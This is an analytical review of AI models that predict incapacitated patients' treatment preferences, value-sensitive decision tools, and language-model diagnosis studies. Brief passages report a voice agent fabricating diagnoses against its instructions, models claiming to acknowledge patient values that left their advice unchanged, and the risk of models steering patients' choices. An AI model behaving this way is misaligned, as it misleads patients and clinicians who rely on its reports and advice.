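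In the version of the case that Marchegiani finds most realistic, Alice's records conflict. For most of her life she belonged to a church that considers it a sin to withdraw life support from paralyzed people, and she often repeated this view. Recently she confided her doubts to a friend, while still telling her family what they expected to hear. Fine-tuning favors whatever appears most often, so the model would reproduce her old view. Earp and colleagues suggested giving more weight to private messages than to social media, but here both views appear in private messages.

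In 2026, Earp and colleagues responded to an earlier form of the worry about general text. They said that the fine-tuning settings determine how far the patient's material outweighs what the model learned before, and that only experiments can show how well this works. Giving the patient's material more weight could help if it contains weak evidence of a preference, but not if it contains none.

Marchegiani would replace the P4 with a "patient preference retriever". A doctor types in a question, and the program searches the patient's records for passages with a related meaning. It returns them verbatim, sorted into those for and against the treatment, each with its date, source and a link to the original. In Marchegiani's mock-up for Alice, the passages against treatment include an email to her sister about not wanting to live hooked up to machines, and those for it include a message to her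 partner, sent during an illness, about not wanting to leave her children. The family and doctors then decide what these passages show.

Readers could check every item the retriever finds, which they can't do with a fine-tuned model. But a search might invade privacy by showing a patient's family that she was having an affair, or by exposing a friend's secret. Marchegiani suggests that an impartial person bound by confidentiality could read the results first. The retriever is still a design, and she reports no test of it.

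### Can weak clues add up?

The dilemma is less clear-cut if evidence comes in degrees, and most people's records probably hold something between a clear statement and nothing. Suppose the stroke patient never mentioned life support but hated giving up driving, would not use a cane, complained about her sister's nursing home, turned down a home helper, and left hospital early after an operation. Suppose also that each of these is 1.5 times as common among people who would refuse treatment as among people who would accept it. If the chance of refusal starts at 50%, one clue raises it only to 60%. Five independent clues multiply the odds by about 7.6 and raise the chance to 88%, which is a fairly strong case even though no single passage would have settled the matter for a reader.

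This calculation is easy to misuse. If all five clues come from one trait, a dislike of being helped, they are closer to one clue than to five, and the chance may be little more than 60%. Also, the figure of 1.5 can only come from studying other people, so Marchegiani would say that the prediction still relies on population patterns. She imagines a model that predicts refusal of life support from orders of Chinese food and a taste for horror films, and it is hard to see how such a prediction would respect anybody's values.

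But the daughter also relies on what she knows of people in general when she infers from her mother's hatred of nursing homes that her mother would refuse treatment. If only direct statements counted, much of relatives' substituted judgment would not count either. It seems better to ask whether a clue expresses something the patient cared about, as the complaint about the nursing home does, unlike the Chinese food.

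The small network in *Who Gets the Kidney?* is a little evidence that indirect material can be enough, but only for questions much like those it was trained on. The retriever doesn't remove the need for inference either. Marchegiani's mock-up includes Alice's registration as an organ donor and her remark that faith was a big part of who she was. Her relatives would still have to work out from these what she would want now, and relatives are often wrong. Having her own words might help them do better than relatives usually do, but this is untested.

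Marchegiani's complaint about fine-tuning is harder to answer. No reliable method traces a fine-tuned model's answer back to particular messages, so nobody could tell whether a message about the nursing home or one about Chinese food had influenced it. A language model could instead predict the patient's preference from the retriever's dated passages, included in its prompt, and the family could compare its answer with those passages. Marchegiani objects that years of records would not fit into a prompt, but a selection would. This combination looks more promising than either proposal alone.

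### Data, accuracy and the family

Earp and colleagues published replies to their critics in 2026, a month before Marchegiani's article appeared. Several critics had pointed out that people curate how they present themselves on social media. Earp and colleagues answer that people also do this in conversations about future care, for example by stressing religious or family values in front of relatives. They would rather use interviews, questionnaires and health records where these exist, and let people choose in advance which sources a model may use.

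If a patient never gave permission, the 2024 proposal lists several options without choosing between them: ask a relative, use only public material, go ahead anyway, or do without the P4. A hospital could run the model on its own computers so that no outside company receives the patient's data, but the friends who wrote to her never agreed to let a hospital use their messages.

A harder problem is deciding what the model should predict. Earp and colleagues agree with one critic that it should predict the treatment that best fits the patient's deeper values, which may differ from what she would have said. For instance, a morbid fear of needles should not rule out intravenous drugs for someone who is unconscious. This aim is sensible, but it makes accuracy difficult to measure. A model that correctly discounted a phobia would seem wrong when scored against people's stated choices. The aim also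 gives a model, or whoever configures it, some room to overrule what the patient would have said.

In 2024 Earp and colleagues thought that a P4 need only be somewhat more accurate than relatives. Critics replied that this ignored the costs of data security, regulation and training, and that a model used to challenge relatives or settle their disputes should clearly outperform them. The 2026 paper concedes that the necessary accuracy is not obvious and that a large improvement would make the strongest case. It adds that even a P4 no better than relatives might be faster, or might help patients who have none. The threshold surely depends on whose judgment the prediction would replace, so a model has to be more accurate than the doctors for a patient with no relatives, and more accurate than the daughter for the stroke patient.

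Other critics would spend the money on advance directives. Earp and colleagues respond that decades of campaigns have had limited success, and they cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning makes treatment more likely to match patients' goals. Funer and Hempeler accept that the record is mixed, but want at least equal effort put into better planning tools. A P4 could also help with advance planning by drafting a directive for someone who still has the capacity to correct and approve it. The approved directive would be that person's own decision, which is what Buchanan and Brock ask for.

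Critics also worry that a prediction will look like the answer, and that a relative who disagrees with it may feel she has to prove her case. Earp and colleagues reply that doctors already expect relatives to explain themselves, that families could decline to see the prediction, and that a disagreement might show that a relative is following her own wishes instead of the patient's. They admit that this could be stressful. Letting families decline protects them from pressure, but those who decline may include the relatives who are most mistaken about the patient's wishes.

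### Unequal errors

A model that is right 71% of the time overall may be less accurate for some groups of patients. If it were right for 73% of a majority that makes up nine-tenths of patients, and for 53% of the remaining tenth, its overall accuracy would still be 71%. Predictions for the minority would be barely better than a coin toss, and nobody would notice unless the developers reported accuracy for each group separately.

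Refolo and colleagues found bias to be a recurring objection in the 16 publications they reviewed. They also describe interviews with 26 people who had acted as surrogates, 21 of whom favored predictors, though concerns included bias against minorities and the use of predictors to limit expensive treatment. A mistaken prediction of refusal would limit treatment and save money while appearing to respect the patient's wishes. These arguments describe what could happen and include no measured difference in error between groups. Developers should measure that difference before any hospital relies on a predictor, counting wrongly predicted refusals and wrongly predicted acceptances separately for each group.

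Personal data would not make the personalized patient preference predictor (P4) immune to bias. Marchegiani points out that the general text used to train language models represents some cultures poorly, and a model relies on that text most when the patient has left few records. People who write little would therefore get the least personalized predictions.

### Best interests, and children

When a surrogate has to fall back on the best-interests standard for an adult patient, a patient preference predictor's (PPP's) estimate of what most people like her would prefer is close to what that standard requires. Doctors could use the estimate as one guide to her interests without claiming that it was her own choice. The autonomy objection is then much weaker, although the worry about unequal errors remains.

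For children, a model would have to predict preferences that they do not yet have. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* (Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp, 2026) discusses Hannah Jones, a British girl whose refusal of a heart transplant made news in 2008. She later changed her mind and had the operation, and at 18 she said she was glad she had. If a model had predicted this, could her doctors have operated at once because it was her own choice?

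Wilkinson and colleagues think that the preferences a child is predicted to have as an adult should not decide her care. When an adult loses capacity, her earlier views about her care have authority because she held them and had a stake in that care. A child's adult self does not exist yet, and may never exist if the child goes untreated, so she can't have a right to decide for the child. Her predicted preferences could still help adults judge the child's best interests, for instance by showing that the child would probably come to accept a treatment she now resists.

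Even a child's later preference is an uncertain guide, because the treatment may shape it. A teenager may build her identity around a choice and always endorse it, or may regret whichever of two bad options she took. The evidence is also biased, since only children who survive can later say whether they are glad of the choice. Predictions that were 80% accurate would clearly improve on those relatives make for adult patients, but it is hard to say whether they would improve on a judgment of a child's best interests, which does not rest on prediction. Wilkinson and colleagues consider such predictions inappropriate for children who will never gain capacity, because nobody could ever check them.

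### The daughter and the 70%

No hospital appears to use a preference predictor to guide care. Refolo and colleagues knew of no working prototype for clinical use in March 2025, and experts told the news site Ars Technica in October 2025 that no hospital was using one. In April 2026 Earp and colleagues were still working on their prototype, and that September Wilkinson and colleagues wrote that the technology for children did not exist. So the stroke patient's doctors are hypothetical, but they would have to act quite differently depending on which position they followed.

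Under Rid and Wendler's mildest version, the doctor shows the daughter the 70% figure and discusses it with her. If the prediction is a weak default, the daughter's objection is enough to stop treatment. If it is a strong default, treatment continues unless she can give a compelling reason to think it contradicts her mother's values. A critic such as John or Sharadin would set aside a figure drawn from other people and ask what her mother cared about. Earp and colleagues would offer a P4's figure as one more piece of evidence, if the daughter agreed to its use, and leave the decision with her and the medical team. Marchegiani would ignore the figure and search the mother's messages. Someone who believes families have their own right to decide would follow the daughter even if she were probably wrong about her mother's wishes.

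The doctor could treat both the model's prediction and the daughter's as evidence. The model's 70% chance of acceptance equals odds of about 2.3 to 1. Relatives are right about 68% of the time. If the daughter is typical, equally reliable when predicting acceptance or refusal, and independent of the model, her prediction of refusal divides those odds by 0.68/0.32, or about 2.1. The result is odds of 1.1 to 1, or a 52% chance that her mother would accept. If relatives tend to err toward too much treatment, the daughter's prediction of refusal is stronger evidence than this calculation assumes, and the chance drops below half.

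A conversation could change the estimate far more. The daughter might recall that her mother nursed a sister after a stroke and said several times that she would never want to live like that. If such remarks are ten times as common among people who would refuse treatment as among those who would accept it, and the model has not already used them, the chance of acceptance falls to 19%. If the daughter can only say that her mother was never fond of hospitals, the chance stays much nearer to 70%. The doctor should therefore ask the daughter why she expects a refusal, and keep the breathing machine running while they talk, because death is irreversible and they can still stop the machine later.

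## What can a model add when the patient can still choose?

Most patients can say what they want, but doctors often act on a mistaken idea of it. *Stop the silent misdiagnosis* (Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn, 2012) cites research in which doctors believed that 71% of patients with breast cancer rated keeping the breast a top priority, but only 7% of patients did. Doctors also believed that 96% of patients considering chemotherapy gave top priority to living as long as possible, but 59% did. These figures compare doctors' beliefs about patients in general with what patients reported, so they don't show how often a doctor misjudges a particular patient. But a doctor who believes that most patients give top priority to keeping the breast will probably misjudge many of them unless she asks what they want.

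Such mistakes usually go unnoticed. Mulley and colleagues imagine two women who have breast surgery they would have been better off without. Linda has the operation because someone mixed up her biopsy results. She never had cancer, and the hospital opens an inquiry at once. Susan is 78 and has both heart failure and breast cancer. After her operation, she learns that a friend with breast cancer chose hormone therapy instead, expecting to die of something else first. Susan would have chosen the same if she had known about it. Nobody opens an inquiry, because her doctor doesn't know that anything went wrong.

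Patients may also choose before they understand the options. In an American study, nearly 90% of patients about to have a planned procedure to widen narrowed heart arteries believed it would lower their risk of a heart attack, despite definitive evidence that it would not. Many patients choose differently when they learn more. In a British trial, an information aid and an interview about preferences reduced the rate of surgery for abnormal menstrual bleeding from 48% to 38%.

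Mulley and colleagues want doctors to make a "preference diagnosis", an inference about what the patient would choose if fully informed. The doctor forms a provisional diagnosis from data on what similar patients want, then revises it by explaining the options and watching how the patient reacts. The first step resembles the patient preference predictor that Rid and Wendler proposed two years later, except that this patient can correct the prediction. Mulley and colleagues insist that the data come from people who are actually ill, because they doubt the value of hypothetical answers, which the Swiss CPR models were trained on. Hardly any suitable data existed in 2012.

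### The values in a ranked list

A model can also misrepresent a patient's wishes even if it isn't designed to predict them. The bioethicist Rosalind McDougall made this argument about Watson for Oncology, a decision-support tool that IBM developed with cancer specialists in New York. It used details from a patient's record to sort treatments into green (recommended), amber (worth considering) and red (not recommended). It ranked them by disease-free survival, roughly how long patients live without the cancer coming back.

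McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, objects that this ranking applies one value, living longer, to every patient. Some patients with a terminal illness want more chemotherapy, while others want only to be comfortable. She also objects that the value is hidden. Nothing prompts the doctor or patient to see the ranking as a value judgment, so they may think the computer has worked out the right answer.

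A small example shows how a ranking depends on values. Suppose that treatment A scores 80 out of 100 for controlling the cancer and 30 for sparing the patient side effects, while treatment B scores 60 and 70. Let w be the weight on controlling the cancer, from 0 to 1. The total scores are

A: 80w + 30(1 − w)

B: 60w + 70(1 − w)

and A is ahead only when w is above 2/3. A list that considers only control of the cancer sets w at 1 and puts A first for everybody. For a patient who cares equally about both, B wins by 65 to 55. The medical facts are the same in both rankings, just as two patients with the same chance of surviving CPR can reasonably make different choices.

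In *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* (2019), the philosopher Ezio Di Nucci replied that the problem is limited to one version of one product. He thinks machine learning is well placed to take account of each patient's values, and certainly better placed than overworked oncologists. He adds that Watson only advises, while the doctor and patient decide. McDougall had anticipated this last point. She thinks a patient's values should determine the ranking from the start, and that a patient who can only react to a finished list has less say in the decision.

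The two positions are closer than they sound, because McDougall herself calls for "value-flexible" systems that rank treatments by the individual patient's priorities. In the example, the patient would set the weight w. Di Nucci worries that including the patient's views in the calculation could make the advice opaque and no longer purely medical. That would be a serious problem if the screen showed only the total. If it shows the two medical scores and the weight separately, the doctor can check the scores and the patient can see what happens when the weight changes.

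Early tests of Watson could not have detected the problem McDougall describes. Di Nucci, Jensen and Tupasela, in *Ethics of medical AI*, point out that these tests measured agreement with oncologists. If the oncologists had misjudged what a patient wanted, agreement with them did not help the patient. In an Indian study with IBM funding, agreement was 96.4% for lung cancer and 81.0% for colon cancer. The researchers counted a case as agreement if the oncologists' treatment appeared anywhere in Watson's green or amber groups, so a case could count even when Watson recommended a different treatment more strongly.

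Debrabander and Mertes (2021), in *Watson, autonomy and value flexibility*, suggest value-congruence as a better measure. This is the degree to which patients' choices match their own values. The measure comes from research on patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or programs that explain the options and help patients work out what matters to them. If value-congruence fell when doctors used Watson, that would be evidence for McDougall's argument, while a rise would be evidence against it.

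### Do language models respond to what patients want?

A doctor can type what the patient cares about into a language model. In *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, Basu (2026) tested how much difference this makes with models from four families. The two test cases were based on real notes, one about a patient on chemotherapy and the other about a patient with chest discomfort, anxiety and a substance use disorder. Each model received 13 versions of each case. One version stated no preference, and the other twelve each added a sentence from the patient. Some of these sentences said that quality of life mattered more than length of life, or the reverse, and others concerned risk, cost, natural remedies, the burden of treatment and how much say the patient wanted.

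Each model recommended a treatment and graded it from 1 (most conservative) to 5 (most aggressive). For eight of the twelve sentences, Basu had specified in advance which way the grade should move.

| Model | Grade with no stated preference | Average shift | Moved as expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 3.5 | 0.6 | 6 of 8 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 2.0 | 0.7 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.0 | 0.5 | 5 of 8 |
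| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0 | 1.1 | 8 of 8 |

A patient who expressed no preference would get more aggressive advice from GPT-5.2 than from Claude or Gemini. The average shifts are 13% to 27% of the four points between the ends of the scale. Basu's text also gives 3% to 7%, which does not fit the paper's own index. The 13% to 27% figures still understate how responsive some models were, because a model that starts at 2 can go down by only one point.

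Claude's and Gemini's grades sometimes failed to change when they should have, but never moved in the wrong direction. Gemini's grade rose by two points when the patient wanted to live as long as possible, but stayed the same when the patient put quality of life first, though it had room to fall. Yet in every usable answer to a stated preference, the model marked the patient's values as acknowledged. A doctor therefore can't take that acknowledgment as evidence that the patient's values changed the advice. She could check by deleting or reversing the patient's stated preference and seeing whether the recommendation changes.

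It is harder to say how much the grades should have changed. A patient with chest discomfort may need much the same tests whatever he thinks about longevity, in which case a good adviser would change little. Only the models graded the recommendations, and Basu ran each version once. The experiment is a pilot with two cases, and models newer than those of February 2026 may respond differently.

Basu also tested six changes to GPT-5.2's instructions, using only the chest case, and none had a statistically significant effect. The original instructions had already told the model to take preferences into account. The number of shifts in the expected direction rose from four to five out of eight when the model had to score each option against several criteria or state its usual leanings first. The average shift fell slightly when the model had to list the patient's values and explain their effect.

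### Showing patients their likely outcomes

A model can instead estimate what will happen to this patient under each option, leaving values out of its output. Jayakumar and colleagues (2021) tested this in a randomized trial of 129 patients with advanced knee osteoarthritis who were considering joint replacement. One group used a decision aid that combined education, questions about their preferences and a machine-learning estimate of how they would do after surgery. The other received only educational material.

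Patients with the aid scored about 20 percentage points higher on a measure of decision quality and reported more shared decision-making. These results are encouraging for the package as a whole, but the trial can't show how much the personalized estimate contributed, because the patients who saw it were also the only ones who answered the questions about preferences. The older aids that Mulley and colleagues describe had already changed patients' choices without any machine learning. To find out what the estimate adds, researchers would have to give both groups the same aid and show one of them average outcomes in place of personal ones.

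A wrong estimate can also lead a well-informed patient to the wrong choice. If the model overestimates the relief from surgery, a patient who weighs pain against risk as she wishes may still have an operation she would have refused had the estimate been accurate. Calibration therefore matters as much here as when a doctor uses a score, and perhaps more, because a patient has less experience to check the number against.

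### Prompting a conversation about goals

Mortality predictions can help more indirectly, by reminding doctors to ask patients about their goals and wishes. Manz and colleagues (2020) tested this with 78 cancer clinicians and 14,607 patients in Pennsylvania. An algorithm estimated each patient's risk of dying within six months. Clinicians received weekly emails that listed their high-risk patients and compared how often they and their colleagues had these conversations. They also received text messages on the day of a high-risk patient's appointment. The researchers randomized the order in which groups of clinicians started receiving the prompts, so that they could compare periods with and without them.

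For high-risk patients, the prompts raised the share of visits with a documented conversation from 3.6% to 15.2%. In a longer follow-up of 20,506 patients in 2023, Manz and colleagues found that the share who received cancer drugs shortly before death fell from 10.4% to 7.5%, so the prompts probably changed some prescribing too. The researchers found no effect on other outcomes that such conversations might influence, namely use of hospice care, deaths in hospital and intensive care at the end of life.

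The emails and texts might also have worked with a simpler list of patients, so the trial does not isolate the algorithm's effect. Still, the model's mistakes do limited harm in this use. A patient flagged by mistake discusses his goals earlier than he needed to, which may upset him but does not deny him treatment. If the model misses someone, the doctor can still raise the subject unprompted.

A doctor who gets a prompt still needs time to talk, and researchers have recently tried giving part of the conversation to a language model. *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of AI-Mediated Serious Illness Conversations* (Rahman, Numata and colleagues, 2026) tested a voice agent with 55 older patients in an American emergency department. The agent asked five questions, including what a good day looked like and what would matter most if time became short. Forty-nine patients finished, in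 about four and a half minutes on average. They rated how well the agent had heard and understood them at 4.25 out of 5, against 4.49 for their doctors. The difference was not statistically significant, but a study this small could easily miss a real difference.

The agent made one serious mistake: in one conversation it made up diagnostic statements, although its instructions forbade it to give diagnoses. Rahman and colleagues traced this and several other failures to a fault in how the software stored the conversation, and saw no more technical failures after fixing it. Their study had no comparison group and did not report whether anyone's treatment changed, so Manz's trial is still much stronger evidence, despite its age.

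Hsu, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *PreCare*, built a website for people in Taiwan who want to record their wishes about life support. One chatbot asks about their values and follows up on short answers, a second answers medical questions, and a third goes through the consequences of each choice. Twelve people compared the site with and without these assistants. With the assistants, they explored their values more, knew more and felt more confident, but people can feel more confident without making choices that suit them better.

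A social worker told Hsu and colleagues about a case that shows why follow-up questions matter. A person stayed silent throughout a planning session and then chose to receive every treatment. The relatives were astonished, kept asking questions afterward, and learned that the person wanted to die with dignity. The person soon changed the decision and had to sign a new document.

### Estimating a patient's trade-offs

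Many people can't put a number on how much they value controlling a disease over avoiding side effects. In *Augmented Patient Preference Incorporated Reinforcement Learning (APP-RL)*, Zhong and Wang (2026) propose to infer that number from a questionnaire. They treat the patient's preference as a hidden quantity, h, and convert it into a weight on efficacy, w, between 0 and 1. When h is 0, the patient cares equally about efficacy and side effects. When h is 1, w is about 0.84, so efficacy counts roughly five times as much as side effects.

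For a yes-or-no question, the method assumes that the chance of a "yes" depends on h through

log(chance of yes / chance of no) = a + b × h.

A question is informative if b is far from zero. In one of Zhong and Wang's simulated questionnaires, a question with a = 1.27 and b = 2.96 gets a "yes" from 16% of people whose h is −1 and 99% of people whose h is 1. Another, with a = 0.42 and b = 0.16, gets a "yes" from 56% and 64%, so the answer gives almost no information about h. The method estimates a and b for every question and h for every patient, alternating between the two until the estimates settle.

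It then uses the weights to score the results of past treatments, and builds a decision tree that assigns treatments to maximize the average score. For an illness with several rounds of treatment, it works backward, first finding the best rule for the last round and then choosing earlier treatments on the assumption that later ones will follow that rule. Patients answer a new questionnaire before each round, because a bad experience with side effects may change what they want.

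This method has been tested only on simulated patients. With two treatments and one round, it found the best treatment for 87% of patients when it learned from 300 people and for about 97% when it learned from 1,000. An older method did so for 71% to 77%. With two rounds and three treatments in each, the new method chose the best treatment in both rounds for 82% to 94% of patients. It was least accurate when the true rule did not have the branching form that the method looks for. These results probably overstate how well the method would work for real patients, because the simulated patients answered the questionnaire exactly as the method assumes.

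A more basic limitation is that preferences affect which rule the method learns, but the rule does not respond directly to each new patient's answers. In the simulations with one round, the best treatment depended only on patients' characteristics, and the finished tree also divides patients by their characteristics. Two patients with the same characteristics but opposite priorities would therefore receive the same recommendation. To meet McDougall's demand, a tool would also have to use the patient's own weighting of priorities in the final comparison, as in the example of treatments A and B.

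An estimated weight need not be exact for this purpose. Suppose a patient's true weight on controlling the cancer is 0.7 and the questionnaire gives 0.6. The tool then recommends B, though A suits her slightly better, by 65 to 63. If her true weight is 0.9, the same recommendation is much worse for her, because A is then better by 75 to 61. Small errors near the weight at which the two treatments score equally do little harm, and a doctor could check for large errors by asking the patient whether the estimated weight sounds right.

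### Could a prediction steer the choice?

Showing a patient a model's prediction of her choice may change what she chooses. Patients often haven't made up their minds when they see a doctor, and many ask what they should do. A message such as "people like you usually choose surgery" could then work as a recommendation. Basu quotes a related warning from the ethicists Allen, Levy and Wilkinson that language models could subtly steer patients toward certain values while the patients are still forming their own.

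Steering would also make a predictor look more accurate than it is. Suppose that a model correctly predicts what 70 of 100 patients would choose without seeing the prediction. If six of the other 30 switch to the predicted option when they see it, 76 patients end up choosing as predicted. The model's measured accuracy would rise from 70% to 76%, although its predictions were no better. If the developers trained the next version on these choices, they would be treating the effect of the earlier predictions as the patients' own preferences. The 86.7% agreement with the experimental CPR agent may include some of this effect, since the researchers asked people whether they agreed with the agent's answers.

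None of the studies of these three uses tested whether models steer patients' choices. Jayakumar's patients saw likely outcomes, Manz's prompts went to clinicians, and Zhong and Wang used simulated patients. Basu measured the reverse effect, how patients' statements influence models. The risk of steering is plausible, but these studies don't show how large it is.

A fairly simple experiment could test whether predictions steer people's choices. Researchers could ask people facing a hypothetical decision for a first choice, then randomly show them a prediction for one option, a prediction for the other, or none, and ask again. If people moved toward whichever option was predicted, the prediction would be steering them. A change of mind is not always bad, because seeing a prediction could lead someone to consider a consequence she had overlooked. Researchers should therefore record what people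 care about beforehand and measure Debrabander and Mertes's value-congruence, to see whether the final choices fit those values better or worse.

In the meantime, a doctor can reduce the risk by asking for the patient's priorities and first choice before showing her a prediction. Mulley and colleagues advise doctors to point out when a choice seems inconsistent with what the patient has said matters to her, and to encourage her to reconsider. A prediction might help a doctor notice this. The doctor can then raise the inconsistency in the patient's own words, without mentioning what other people choose.

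## When does a model judge better than a clinician?

Deferring to a model's estimate of an outcome makes a doctor more accurate only if the model predicts better than she does for patients like hers, with the information available when she has to decide. Researchers began comparing the predictions of formulas and professionals almost a century ago, and their results still shape the debate about newer models.

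### Formulas against professionals

In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 parolees in Illinois. He counted how many of 21 facts about each parolee, such as age and number of earlier offenses, experts considered favorable. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) reports that this count predicted success on parole slightly less well than three prison psychiatrists did, but predicted failure much better. The psychiatrists also left many cases undecided, while the count gave a prediction for everyone.

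In his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of clinical prediction, where a person weighs the facts in their head, with statistical prediction, where a formula or table combines them. The formula did at least as well in essentially every comparison. Grove and his colleagues later gathered 136 studies on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. They counted a study for one side only if the gap was about as large as 60% correct against 50%. Their 1996 count had 64 studies favoring the formula, 64 roughly equal and 8 favoring the professional, while their full report in 2000 gives 63, 65 and 8. In most studies, the professionals had all the formula's information and more. Experienced professionals did little or no better against the formula than beginners.

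Formulas were usually as good as professionals and often better. A doctor who defers to a formula that is only as accurate as she is may save time, but she gains no accuracy. The advantage is less clear for simple diagnostic rules in medicine. A rule and a doctor often trade off missed diagnoses against false alarms differently, so the better choice depends on which mistake is worse.

One reason the formulas succeed is that they always give a fact the same weight. A doctor may take low blood pressure less seriously after a patient with it unexpectedly recovers. Grove and Meehl cite research in which formulas with equal or even randomly scrambled weights did remarkably well. Much of the gain therefore seems to come from applying any sensible weights consistently, and less from finding the best ones.

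Formulas also benefit from feedback, because the people who fit them have records of what happened to hundreds or thousands of patients. An emergency doctor who sends a patient home seldom learns whether her diagnosis was right, and the cases she does hear about are probably the dramatic ones.

Some clinicians object that statistics about a group don't apply to a unique patient. Grove and Meehl reply with the example of someone who asks how often an operation works and how many people die of it. Nobody would be satisfied if the doctor said that percentages are irrelevant because this patient is unique. They accept, however, that choosing the right group can be hard. Meehl, for example, was 75 and had a damaged heart valve, which raised his chance of dying within a year, but he also walked five miles a day and had quit smoking, which lowered it. Each added fact narrows the group and gives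 a different, equally correct probability, until the group is too small to give a stable one.

### The broken leg

Meehl also described when a person should overrule a formula. In his example, a sociologist's equation gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the movies on Friday night. The sociologist then learns that the professor has broken his leg and is in a hip cast. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are rare, but a man in a hip cast won't go to the movies. Similarly, a doctor may know that an alarming blood result in a patient's record came from somebody else's sample, while the model treats it as the patient's own.

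Clinicians can easily see a "broken leg", a special fact that justifies overruling the formula, where there is none. Grove and Meehl point out that a clinician and a formula are equally accurate when they make the same prediction, so only their disagreements can make one more accurate than the other. If clinicians were usually right when they overruled the formula, they would be more accurate overall, and the comparisons show that they are not. But in many disagreements the clinician has no special fact and has only weighed the ordinary facts differently. Including these cases could hide some good decisions to overrule the formula.

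Suppose a doctor and a formula each make a yes-or-no prediction for 100 patients. They agree about 70 and are right about 52 of those. They disagree about 30. For 6 of these, the doctor knows a relevant fact that the formula doesn't include, and she is right about 5. For the other 24, she has weighed the same facts differently, and she is right about 7. The doctor is therefore right 64 times (52 + 5 + 7) and the formula 70 times (52 + 1 + 17). If she overruled the formula only when she knew a relevant fact it didn't include, she would be right 74 times (52 + 5 + 17), which is better than either alone.

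In 1996, Grove and Meehl knew of no study that had tested whether real doctors can do this. They recommended a high threshold for overruling the model. The professor's case is clear because anyone can check that he is in a cast and everyone knows what a cast prevents him from doing. A doctor's impression that a patient has a strong will to live is a much weaker reason to overrule the model, since she may be wrong about his will and about its effect on survival.

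### Language models on written cases

Burgess's method could use only the 21 facts on his list. A language model can process the whole written record, so it may use a rare fact that no formula includes.

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases. Half, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone, given a prompt the researchers had developed for the purpose, scored 16 points higher than the physicians with conventional resources. The 95% confidence interval for that difference was wide,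 from 2 to 30 points, because the comparison used only three GPT-4 runs of the same six cases.

That experiment took place in late 2023, and later models did better still. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the same six cases to OpenAI's o1-preview, which scored a median of 97%. They also tested it on 143 published cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and its list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78% of them. The model may have seen some of these cases in training, but its accuracy was similar on cases published before its training data ended (79.8%) and after (73.5%), and with so few cases the difference could be due to chance.

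Written cases leave out much of a doctor's work. Somebody has already talked to the patient, examined him, ordered the tests and decided which findings to include. Such cases also have a known answer, and few people write up minor illnesses that clear up on their own. Bokov, Panin and colleagues (2026), in *AI CONSILIUM*, add that a second opinion involves more than a diagnosis. They cite research on human second opinions in which the second doctor, in some settings, changed the treatment more often than the diagnosis, and it was not always clear who was right. They also describe a test on 2,400 real cases in which models had to gather information and follow guidelines. The results showed that a model can diagnose accurately and still do badly at other steps.

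### Language models and real patients

In the same study, Brodeur and colleagues used the records of 79 real patients from a Boston emergency department. OpenAI's o1 and two experienced physicians each gave second opinions, as lists of possible diagnoses, at three points in a patient's stay. Two other physicians scored the lists and almost never guessed which ones came from a model. They judged whether each list contained the right diagnosis or something very close.

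| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Seen by an emergency doctor | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

The model's lead over the physicians was largest when the least information was available. When patients arrived, it correctly diagnosed nine more of them than the better physician did. By the time they were admitted, its lead was only three patients out of 79, which could easily be due to chance. *Science* published the study in April 2026 with slightly different figures, which Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) gives as 67% for the model and 55% for physicians.

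In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026), Adam Rodman, one of the researchers, says that the model works with the messy data of a real emergency department. That is a fair description of the records, but the nurses and doctors who wrote them had seen the patient and chosen what to include, so the model still depended on their judgment. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency doctors mostly decide how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do at once. A doctor can make these decisions well without knowing the exact diagnosis.

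A more demanding test requires the model to interview the patient. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test of AMIE, a Google system. AMIE interviewed 100 patients by text chat up to five days before an urgent-care appointment in Boston, while a physician watched in case of danger. For the 98 who then saw a clinician, AMIE's list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis 90% of the time, and its first suggestion was right 56% of the time. Physicians who did not know the source rated AMIE's diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians'. They also found no significant difference in how safe or appropriate the treatment plans were, but rated the clinicians' plans as more practical and more cost-effective.

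The clinicians had the advantage of being able to examine the patient, and they had usually seen AMIE's list before the visit. The study also left out emergencies, pregnant patients and mental-health complaints, and its participants were younger than the clinic's usual urgent-care patients. So for fairly straightforward complaints, AMIE and the clinicians were roughly equal at diagnosis, but the clinicians were better at deciding what to do next. By contrast, on five written cases about what to do next, o1-preview had scored 86% and physicians 34%. The models and the scoring differed, but it is probably also easier to propose a good plan for a written case because nobody has to carry it out.

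A good result for one model doesn't carry over to another. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (2026) compared several models with physicians on about 150 primary-care cases. On an exploratory scale from 0 to 100, Opus scored 90.3 for its choice of tests, Gemini 72.1 and the physicians 66.9. For initial treatment, the scores were 86.6, 62.9 and 61.2, so Gemini was less than two points ahead of the physicians. Graders rated the plans, so the scores don't show how patients would have fared.

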